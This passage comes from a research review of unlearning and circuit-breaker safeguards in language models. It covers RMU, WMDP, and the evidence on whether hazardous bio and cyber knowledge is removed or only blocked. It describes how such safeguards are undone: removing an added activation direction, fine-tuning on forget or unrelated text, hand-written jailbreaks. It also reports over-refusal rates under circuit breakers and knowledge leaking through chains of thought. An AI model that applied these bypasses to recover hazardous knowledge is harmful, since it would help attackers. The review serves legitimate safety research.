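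Arditi and Chughtai also have a theory about where the vector comes from and why the restored answers are still often wrong. RMU's code changes only the weights that determine what an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, not the ones that determine when the neuron is active. A neuron that responded to virology before RMU should therefore still respond to it, but now add junk. If that neuron used to contribute something useful to the answer, blocking the junk won't bring that contribution back. Their first attempts to check this were inconclusive.

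### The same test on Gemma

In March 2026, duahaulaplanh published a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, based on an undergraduate thesis. It includes the missing control, a random direction at right angles to the junk direction:

| Gemma-2-2B | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| RMU without the junk direction | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
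| RMU without a random direction | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |

Removing the junk direction restored 74.2% of the lost accuracy on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity, according to duahaulaplanh, though the accuracies in the table give 75.4% and 66.1%. Removing the random direction restored almost nothing, so the recovery depends on the particular direction.

The biology result is much more reliable than the cybersecurity one. The small Gemma model did poorly on cybersecurity questions even before RMU, which lowered its score by only about 8 points. The 65.8% recovery therefore amounts to just 5.4 points, and chance could change that considerably.

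The tuberculosis answer also became fluent, but it wasn't informative. The model wrote that the modern strains are more virulent because they are more likely to cause disease.

Duahaulaplanh also ran the test in reverse, adding the junk direction to the original model's activations. A classifier then predicted from the activations whether the model was about to write junk. The average score was 0.54, compared with 0.09 for a direction taken from a broader set of harmful requests. This suggests that the junk direction can cause junk in a model without RMU, but the classifier is unreliable. Another language model had labeled 80% of the classifier's 2,000 training examples as junk, which duahaulaplanh attributes to the small Gemma model's inability to answer many of the questions. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize ordinary failures as well as the kind that RMU causes.

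#### One mechanism or two?

The junk directions for biology and cybersecurity had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers of Gemma. Duahaulaplanh took this as a sign that one mechanism handles both subjects, and averaged the two directions to get the one used in the table. But two draws of RMU's random vector would already be about that similar, so much of the overlap could come from how RMU chooses its targets.

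The biology and cybersecurity directions overlap a great deal but aren't interchangeable. Removing only the cybersecurity direction raised biology accuracy to 48.4%, nearly as high as the 50.4% from removing only the biology direction. But removing only the biology direction raised cybersecurity accuracy to just 29.5%, compared with 33.8% from removing only the cybersecurity direction.

#### What triggers the vector?

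To find out what produces the junk direction, duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder to split Gemma's activations at layer 5 into features, each with a short description of the text it responds to, and then computed which features would most increase the junk direction a few layers later. In the RMU model, these features included ones for words about infectious diseases and for medical imaging terms. In the original model, the features most closely linked to the same direction were for unrelated topics, such as memory management in the programming language C++.

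Duahaulaplanh concludes that RMU builds the junk direction out of the model's own knowledge of the subject. A more cautious reading is that these features only trigger it. The model could already detect text about disease, and RMU trained it to produce a large vector when it does. That would explain why the nonsense begins at a word like "virulence", but the vector itself need not have anything to do with disease.

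The study covers one small model, and duahaulaplanh notes that the results may not hold for larger ones. Still, the main finding now has support from two models of different families. In both, removing the added vector restored most of the lost biology accuracy and made the sample answers readable again.

### How much of this applies to circuit breakers?

Part of the explanation for RMU also applies to circuit breakers. The training doesn't teach the model what to reply. In Llama-3 and Mistral, the layers above layer 20 keep their original weights, so they also receive activations that they never learned to process.

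Dang and colleagues' derivation doesn't apply to the rerouting loss, because the derivation requires a single target that all the activations approach. The rerouting loss sets no such target, and a model can bring that loss to 0 without giving different texts similar activations.

For example, training could turn the activations of two tokens, (4, 3) and (0, 5), by 90 degrees, to (−3, 4) and (−5, 0). Each is now at a right angle to its original, so the rerouting loss is 0. The cosine similarity between the two tokens' activations is still 0.6, and all the information that distinguished them is still there. But a later layer with unchanged weights processes the activations as if they had not been turned. If that layer relies on the first entry, it used to get 4 and 0, and now it gets −3 and −5. The output can therefore be nonsense even though no large vector has obscured the information.

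It is unclear which of these happens in practice. Zou and colleagues measured rising norms, which suggests that circuit breakers often add a large vector, as RMU does. Sondej and Yang's analysis of the cosine loss also gives a reason to expect this. But in the bomb-making example, the norms at layer 10 hardly grew while the directions changed sharply, which looks more like a rotation.

Arditi and Chughtai tried removing what RMU adds, but Zou and colleagues didn't try this with circuit breakers. Their attack on the activations rarely succeeded, but it pushed the model toward harmful text in general and did not target the change the circuit breaker had made, so we can't learn much from its failure about what causes the gibberish.

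## Is the knowledge removed, or only blocked?

RMU seems mostly to block knowledge. Researchers who had an RMU model's weights have restored most of its lost WMDP accuracy, sometimes with so little new text that the model can't have learned the answers from it. The tests that suggested the knowledge was gone looked at the model's activations or replies, which RMU disrupts whether or not the weights still hold the facts. There is less evidence on circuit breakers, but it also suggests that they mostly block knowledge.

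### What would removal mean?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Their definition can be illustrated with a fact that nobody could guess, such as that the World Health Organization began in 1948 rather than 1949. If it had begun in 1949, a developer could have trained a model and applied unlearning in exactly the same way. Unlearning removes the fact only if nobody could tell from the finished weights which of the two dates was true.

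In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning procedure. Removal means:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by seeing another. With two equally likely answers, it is 1 bit if the weights are enough to identify the correct one and 0 if they don't help at all. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess, because a model can often work out other facts from general knowledge it is supposed to keep.

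A model's output can't show that knowledge has been removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its output, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did, which showed that its weights still held something useful about the language. They found the same with models that appeared to have forgotten multiplication and division.

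A successful recovery is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a researcher recovers a fact without supplying it, the weights must have held it. A failed attempt may mean that the fact is gone or that the attempt was poor. Recovery after training on the forget texts is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time doesn't settle this, because there is no reliable baseline for how long relearning should take if the facts are gone.

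### The evidence for removal

The best evidence for removal comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. For a four-option question, it learns a vector w and a constant b for each option:

score for option k = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the activation at one layer, and the probe picks the option with the highest score. If the activation contains the answer in a simple form, the probe can find it even when the model's output doesn't show it.

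Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the RMU models on half of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so Li and colleagues concluded that RMU doesn't just hide the information superficially.

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (2026), got a similar result with a "logit lens", which turns each layer's activations into logits as if that layer were the model's last. In the original Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions peaked between layers 17 and 22. In the RMU version, accuracy stayed close to chance at most layers and rose only a little between those two.

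These results rule out one kind of blocking, in which the model works out the answer as usual and suppresses it just before the output. But they don't show that the weights have lost the answer. Deeb and Roger object that probes can detect information in the activations but aren't powerful enough to detect it in the weights. A fact stored in the weights appears in the activations only when the model retrieves it. RMU disturbs Zephyr's activations at layer 7, about ten layers before the original model's accuracy peaks. If the disturbed activations no longer trigger the retrieval, a probe will find nothing, even if the weights that store the fact haven't changed.

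The other evidence for removal is the failed attack on the RMU version of Yi-34B. Li and colleagues' automated prompt search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU version still wrote gibberish after 2,500.

### Why a failed prompt search is weak evidence

The search changes the prompt using the gradient, which estimates how much each small change would help. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU leaves the search with almost no gradient to follow.

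As in their derivation of the nonsense, they assume that every forget token's activation at layer ℓ is close to c·u. By the chain rule:

effect of the prompt on the reply = effect of the prompt on the activation × effect of the activation on the reply

The target c·u was fixed before training, so changing the prompt barely changes the activation. The prompt's effect on the reply is the product of its effect on the activation and the activation's effect on the reply, so it is also close to zero. What the layers above ℓ have stored affects only the second factor, so the search would fail in the same way whether those layers had kept every fact or lost them all.

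Dang and colleagues use this to explain why RMU resists attacks, and say that the failed search on Yi-34B implicitly confirms it. A missing gradient may be a good defense against this kind of search, but it also makes the failed search very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

The real gradient probably wasn't quite zero. In the biology test, the RMU model's reply began with almost exactly the search's target words, then broke down into repetitions of "more". So the gradient gave the search some guidance, but the model still didn't answer the question. This is slightly better evidence of removal than if the search had failed completely, but it is only one reply.

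People can write jailbreaks by hand, without using gradients. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which such jailbreaks got hazardous information out of RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks.

### The evidence for blocking

RMU changes very little of the model. Li and colleagues themselves write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it works on only three layers. In Zephyr-7B, it changes only the MLP output weights in those layers, about 176 million of the model's 7.2 billion weights, or 2.4%. It would be surprising if nearly everything the model had learned about dangerous biology and hacking were stored in that 2.4%.

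#### Training on the forget texts

Li and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could undo the unlearning. They trained an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget texts, and its WMDP score recovered. The model had been unlearned with CUT, RMU's predecessor, but later tests of RMU gave similar results.

Tian and Zhou fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr on small numbers of samples from the biology forget texts. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.1% to 48.4% after 10 samples, 62.4% after 15 and 63.9% after 50. The original model scored 64.6%. Fifty samples can't contain the answers to most of the 1,273 questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must have already been in the weights.

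But part of the increase may be recovered test-taking skill rather than knowledge, because RMU disrupts a model's ability to read the answer options as well as its knowledge of the facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that had lost every relevant fact could therefore still score well above the 25% expected from guessing, as long as it could read the options and had picked up tricks like this one. This makes scores between about 45% and 55% hard to interpret, but a score of 64% is much harder to explain without knowledge.

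#### Training on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids teaching the model the answers. They divided the unlearned facts into groups chosen so that the facts in one group wouldn't help anyone guess those in another. They then retrained the model on some groups and tested it on a group they had held back. If the model does well on the held-back facts, it must still have had them before the retraining.

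They applied RMU and two other methods to Llama-3-8B, using the dates of 20th-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone earns part of the score. If the original model scored 70% on a four-option test, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is still 81% of the original margin over guessing. The result for dates is especially useful, because choosing the longest answer doesn't help when all the answers are years.

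Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning may look more robust when the model learned the facts only recently, through fine-tuning. Shkabrii and colleagues' results on invented people may therefore not apply to knowledge from the original training.

#### Training on unrelated data

Recovery after training on unrelated data is even stronger evidence of blocking, because the data contains no relevant facts to learn. In a study posted on LessWrong in 2026, a researcher tried this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. The researcher also repeated Arditi and Chughtai's direction-removal test on each model.

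Besides RMU and NPO, the study covered GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a retain term, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know. ILU is added to other methods and is meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | WMDP-Bio with the direction removed | WMDP-Bio after unrelated fine-tuning | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
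|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | no confirmed recovery | 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | no confirmed recovery | 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

The RMU model had lost 45 points, and fine-tuning on data unrelated to biology restored 41 of them. Its MMLU score fell slightly during the fine-tuning, so a general improvement can't explain the gain. The GradDiff model's MMLU score, however, rose by 30 points, so that model had probably just recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text in response to any prompt, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

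The researcher also tested whether ordinary refusals were hiding the knowledge. In the model trained with RMU and ILU, removing the direction that controls refusals cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but WMDP accuracy didn't rise. RMU's block therefore seems to be separate from refusal, at least in that model.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with all these scores. The researcher read a sample of the RMU model's explanations for answers that became correct once the direction was removed. Only 40% supported the answer, 37% were contradictory or incoherent, and the rest didn't support the answer either way. Among answers that had been right all along, 37% of the explanations were also contradictory, compared with about 7% for the original Llama. A lot of this incoherence therefore comes from the RMU model itself rather than the recovery. The samples were small, but they fit the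 suspicion that a score of 53.9% overstates how much usable knowledge has come back.

Tian and Zhou report a result that seems to conflict with the rest. When they fine-tuned their RMU version of Zephyr on up to 500 samples of Wikipedia text, its accuracy on the biology questions rose only to 31.5%, while the NPO version rose to 60.2% with the same data. One likely reason is that Wikipedia is also RMU's usual retain set. RMU's training has already kept activations on this text close to normal, so more training on it may have little to correct. The result shows that some fine-tuning fails to undo RMU's block, but it can't show that the knowledge was removed.

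### A shallow block and a deeper loss

Arditi and Chughtai divide RMU's effect into two parts. The shallow part is the large vector that RMU adds, which accounts for the accuracy that came back when they removed the junk direction. They attribute the remaining gap, about 29% of the loss on biology and 55% on cybersecurity, to a deeper change that makes the knowledge inaccessible even without the junk direction.

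They suspect that RMU has repurposed neurons that used to help with the answers, so that these neurons now add junk. If those neurons held the knowledge, RMU has deleted some of it, but none of the later studies discussed here tests this directly.

In the 2026 results on Llama-3-8B, removing the direction restored 26 of the 45 lost points, while fine-tuning the same RMU model on unrelated data restored 41. So about 15 points that had looked like a deeper loss came back without any biology in the training data. Since that data couldn't have retaught the biology facts, the repurposed neurons can't have been the only place where the model stored them.

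Perhaps the neurons mainly helped later layers find the facts, and fine-tuning restored that help or created another way to find them. Or the researcher's estimate of the direction may have been imprecise, so removing it left part of the shallow block in place. Fine-tuning failed to recover only about 4 points. These may be a real loss or a side effect of the fine-tuning, which also lowered the model's MMLU score by 3 points. For this one model, at least, most of the "deeper" loss was harder to reverse but not permanent.

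### Do circuit breakers remove anything?

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breakers as a way to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, though Zou and colleagues hadn't designed the method to delete knowledge. O'Brien's team used a model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) that they had trained themselves, and placed adapters at six layers, from layer 5 to layer 30.

Without tampering, the circuit breakers worked well. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly disappeared. Adding latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, didn't prevent this. Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught the model much expert virology, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in its weights.

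This version of the method uses different layers and training data from the published one. Even so, circuit breakers trained on harmful replies seem unlikely to delete more knowledge than circuit breakers trained on the knowledge itself.

### Never learning it in the first place

The surest way to keep a fact out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology forget set. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents among these. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and it didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

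On standard tests, the filtered models looked no better than the ones with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than the circuit-breaker models. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the circuit-breaker models did. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia didn't raise their scores at all. A model that never learned the material should behave this way, and RMU and circuit-breaker models don't.

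A filtered model can still use an answer if the prompt includes a passage containing it. Circuit breakers largely prevented this, presumably because they respond to the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breakers were the most resistant across the range of attacks, but none of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

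Filtering also can't help a model that is already trained. The models tested were fairly weak, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A more capable model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

### Copying the behavior into a new model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used distillation to turn blocking into something closer to removal. In their experiment with the oracle, a student that started from random weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model had copied the same outputs but relearned Korean quickly, so the difference must have come from what remained in its original weights.

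They then trained student models to copy the outputs of unlearned models, including RMU models. A student doesn't learn knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't show in its outputs. The students of RMU models relearned both Korean and arithmetic considerably more slowly than the RMU models themselves.

The arithmetic result was weaker because RMU had produced a poor teacher model. RMU cut accuracy on addition and subtraction, which the model was supposed to keep, from 87.5% to about 62%, and left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, which it was supposed to forget. Another method, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget texts, kept about 80% on addition and subtraction and left only 1.3% on multiplication and division.

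Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) · teacher's weights + α · β · random noise

The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α = 0, and from scratch when α = 1 and β = 1. A larger α wipes out more of the hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to recover the teacher's useful abilities. On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version relearned as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computing power needed to train that model.

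The results on WMDP are more modest. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25, and it slowed the relearning of both biology and cybersecurity after RMU. But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the students too briefly, on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training used. That seems plausible, but they haven't yet shown that the full version works on a model of this kind.

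### Training a model to resist relearning

Tian and Zhou keep RMU's loss and try to make its effect harder to reverse. Their method, ALMPU, finds the attention heads that matter most for the forget texts, then disturbs the output of those heads during unlearning. The aim is for the unlearning to hold even when later training changes the model slightly. These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions after fine-tuning on the forget texts:

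| Samples from the forget set | RMU | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 61.8% | 45.4% |
| 50 | 63.9% | 57.8% |

ALMPU clearly slows how quickly the knowledge returns. But after 50 samples the model has regained about 80% of what it lost, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there. The test of the filtered models used 300 million tokens of similar text.

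Slow relearning helps a developer because it makes an attack take more work, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that some methods deliberately make a model harder to fine-tune, and such a model can relearn slowly even if its weights still contain every fact.

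## When does the damage reach harmless questions?

RMU does the most damage to a model's answers on subjects close to the forgotten one and on ordinary questions that mention it. Circuit breakers make a model refuse ordinary requests slightly more often. In models that reason at length before answering, RMU-style training can also ruin performance in mathematics, even when the target is unrelated to mathematics. Most of these effects don't show up in average benchmark scores.

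### Neighboring subjects

After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only one point on MMLU as a whole. The scores that Li and colleagues report for single subjects look very different:

| MMLU subject | Before RMU | After RMU | Share of margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 3% |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 50% |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 89% |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 96% |
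| All 57 subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 97% |

The model now does no better than guessing on virology questions, even though they come from student exams. It also lost half of its usable knowledge of computer security. It kept almost all of its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, which are broader subjects.

These losses barely affect the average. If all 57 subjects have equal weight, a loss of 26.5 points in virology lowers the average by 26.5 / 57, or 0.46 points. The 20 points lost in computer security lower it by another 0.35.

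Unlearning a harmless subject also damaged a neighboring one. When Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn law, accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

Some of this loss may be an expected result of unlearning rather than damage. Some basic virology is presumably a building block of dangerous virology, so a model that had lost the dangerous kind might well do worse on the exam. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain that WMDP never specifies which related knowledge should survive, which leaves open how much of the loss is damage. But Li and colleagues focused WMDP mainly on offensive topics so that unlearning would spare defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols, and a virology score at the level of guessing is hard to reconcile with that aim. They also concede that unlearning cybersecurity may hurt defenders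 as much as attackers.

For comparison, Thaker and colleagues tried a much cruder approach, a classifier that decides which questions to block. It brought WMDP's biology score down to 31.7%, about the same as RMU, while virology stayed at 49.4% and computer security at 66.0%. This suggests that the virology loss isn't inevitable, but the test favored the classifier because they trained it on half of the benchmark questions. When they trained it on WMDP's forget texts instead, it did no better than chance on the questions. The successful version may have learned to recognize how WMDP questions are phrased rather than whether they are dangerous. This version also left the cybersecurity score at 39.8%, far above RMU's.

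### When a harmless question contains a forget word

A question can trigger RMU's damage without being about viruses. Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the virus might have been an acceptable answer to those.

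The change should make the questions slightly easier, since a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most of them, and the original Zephyr generally improved. The RMU version's accuracy instead fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% on college biology, to near the level of guessing. A version that combined RMU with latent adversarial training did worse than guessing in every category tested.

We would expect this if a hazardous word distorts the activations of the tokens after it. The model picks a letter only after reading all four options, so the virus name always comes before its answer.

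Thaker and colleagues deliberately assume the weakest possible adversary, a user who asks a normal question in plain English and isn't trying to attack the model. Real questions often mix topics. For example, a student might mention a virus in a question about economics or history.

Other unlearning methods also handle mixed questions badly. Thaker and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, by asking about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to that question and answered the one about the retained author correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. A third method uses a classifier to detect forgotten authors, but the classifier missed this one, so the method revealed the fact it was supposed to hide while answering both questions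 correctly.

#### Forget words as triggers

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to a backdoor attack. The attacker slips examples into the training data that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with a chosen output. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

RMU's training data has the same structure, with the target c·u as the output. The easiest way for the model to lower both losses is to learn which words occur only in the forget texts and produce the large vector when one of them appears. Those words become triggers, though the developer didn't intend this, because the loss doesn't require the model to check whether the rest of the text is dangerous.

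Dang and colleagues also model this mathematically. They assume that a forget word shifts the activation of a harmless question by a small random amount ε, with mean zero and variance η in each entry. As in their derivation of the nonsense, this shift makes the output random too, and a larger η makes the answer more erratic.

The assumption fits RMU poorly. The experiments that removed the junk direction found a large vector that points the same way each time, whereas ε is assumed to be small and equally likely to point in any direction. The derivation is still useful because it predicts that a longer target c should make a model more sensitive to forget words. Dang and colleagues confirmed this at layer 7 of Zephyr, for both RMU and Adaptive RMU. Deeper layers need a larger c for the unlearning to work at all, so this sensitivity is a reason to apply RMU at an early layer.

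#### Adding noise to the retain activations

Their remedy changes only the retain loss. At each training step, they add a random vector δ to the frozen model's activation on retain text and use the result as the target:

retain loss per token = ‖M_updated(t) − (M_frozen(t) + δ)‖²

Each entry of δ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances on ordinary text, so that a stray forget word does less harm. The method needs no extra passes through the model.

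It isn't obvious why this should work. If the activations have d entries, the average of the new loss over the noise is:

average loss = ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² + dν

The last term is a constant, so on average the noisy loss moves the weights in the same direction as the ordinary one. Any benefit must come from the randomness that the noise adds to each update. This randomness may push training toward solutions where small changes matter less, which is roughly how Dang and colleagues interpret their results.

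They also describe the method as theoretically guaranteed, which is too strong. Their theorem estimates the probability that the noise-trained model cancels the effect of a forget word:

P ≈ ½ − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

Here r is the model's sensitivity with the forget word in the question divided by its sensitivity without it. With η = ν and r = 1, the probability is about 0.35. More noise raises the probability, but it always stays below one half because the arctan term is always positive.

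The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. Dang and colleagues repeated the answer-swapping test on Zephyr:

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with a forget word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| RMU with noise | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Adaptive RMU with noise | 30.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| NPO | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 |
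| NPO with noise | 27.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 |

The noise helps every method in the table, and it removes nearly all of the damage from Adaptive RMU. Plain RMU recovers 5 of the 12.5 points it lost relative to the original model. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, improved plain RMU by only about 2 points and made Adaptive RMU worse.

A forget word in a harmless question does far more damage to a model unlearned with NPO, which trains on the model's output, than to one unlearned with RMU. So sensitivity to single words isn't limited to methods that target activations, and RMU is one of the more robust methods in this respect.

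The drop for plain RMU is much smaller than the one Thaker and colleagues found, even though both groups used Zephyr and the same kind of swap. Different RMU training runs could explain this. The wording of the test could also explain it, since the sample prompt that Dang and colleagues print contains "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus. Both groups found a drop, so the direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain.

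The noise makes unlearning slightly less effective, raising WMDP accuracy by about 1.5 points for both versions of RMU. The noise-trained models also relearn the forgotten material faster when fine-tuned on forget texts. Dang and colleagues suspect that the smoothing that protects harmless questions also makes further training easier. This could outweigh the benefit for a developer who releases the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune the model.

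### Pushing some entries harder than others

Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (SRMU), a variant of RMU from December 2025, tries to spare harmless text by concentrating the push on the entries of the activation that matter most for the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* describes how it scores each entry. With v_f as the entry's average value on forget texts and v_r as its average on retain texts, the best-performing version uses:

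importance = log(1 + v_f / v_r)

Dividing by the largest score scales all the scores to at most 1. The target for each entry is then c × sign × importance, with the sign chosen at random for each entry. The rest of the loss is the same as in RMU.

Suppose two entries average 4 and 1 on forget texts, and both average 1 on retain texts. Their importance scores are log 5 = 1.61 and log 2 = 0.69, which rescale to 1 and 0.43. With c = 10 and the signs + and −, the target is (10, −4.3). SRMU pushes the first entry, which is unusually active on forget texts, more than twice as far as the second.

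The method is less selective than it sounds. An entry with an importance near zero gets a target near zero, so the loss pushes it toward zero instead of leaving it unchanged. In practice this may not matter much. When the researchers set the whole target to zero as a check, WMDP accuracy hardly changed, which fits the view that RMU works by making activations longer.

SRMU was tested on Zephyr with the WMDP forget sets, once with Wikipedia as the retain set and once with harmless texts from the same fields as the forget sets. In the harmless biology texts, 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of word pairs overlap with the forget set. For cybersecurity, the figures are 27.5% and 12.3%.

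| Method | Retain set | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Wikipedia | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| SRMU | Wikipedia | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| RMU | Same fields | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| SRMU | Same fields | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

SRMU improves on plain RMU only slightly with Wikipedia but substantially with same-field texts, where its average WMDP accuracy is 37.7%, compared with 44.8% for plain RMU at about the same MMLU score. But SRMU with same-field texts is still worse on every measure than plain RMU with Wikipedia, so a developer would have little reason to choose it based on these numbers.

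The reason to accept them would be that same-field texts protect virology and computer security, but the paper gives only the overall MMLU score, which can't show whether they do. An ablation with Wikipedia as the retain set gives better evidence for selectivity. When the researchers dropped the importance scores and pushed all entries equally, MMLU fell to 51.7%. WMDP accuracy also fell, from 27.2% to 25.0%, so part of the extra damage may come from a stronger push.

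### Ordinary requests under circuit breakers

For circuit breakers, the usual worry is over-refusal, which means turning down requests that are perfectly fine. Zou and colleagues measured it with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They selected 500 non-toxic requests in English:

| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 6.2% |
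| Mistral-7B | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B with adversarial training (R2D2) | 10.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% |

For Llama-3, refusals rise from 11 to 31, or about one extra in every 25 requests, which is too large an increase to put down to chance. For Mistral, they rise from 10 to 17, which could be chance.

For someone deciding whether to add circuit breakers, the fair comparison is between the same model with and without them, and Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled with them. Zou and colleagues point out that their models still refuse far less than Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. The count for models with circuit breakers includes replies with high perplexity, so some of the 31 refusals may have been nonsense in reply to a normal request, but the rate doesn't show how many.

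Most WildChat requests are far from the boundary between harmful and harmless. Questions that sound dangerous but aren't would be a harder test. XSTest is the obvious collection of such questions, but it isn't a useful test here because Zou and colleagues put it in the retain set.

*X-Boundary* (2025) finds that the activations of some safe requests lie close to those of harmful ones, and that existing defenses treat these safe requests as harmful. Simko and colleagues pointed out that the circuit-breaker loss doesn't keep harmful activations apart from harmless ones. X-Boundary adds an explicit objective that separates harmful activations from those of borderline safe requests.

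On Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary and circuit breakers stopped ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, equally well, and better than the other defenses compared. But X-Boundary's average over-refusal rate was 20.05% lower, so circuit breakers seem to refuse more than they need to in order to protect against this attack. Better training data near the boundary between harmful and harmless questions might achieve some of the same improvement without a new loss function.

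### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, between special markers before they give a final answer. RMU can remove information from the final answer but leave it in the working. The training can also damage the model's ability to reason about any subject.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two models trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. The accuracy of their final answers on WMDP fell to about 31%. But another language model checked their chains of thought and found that 19.7% of the smaller model's and 31.2% of the larger model's contained relevant knowledge, correctly eliminated wrong options or supported the right answer.

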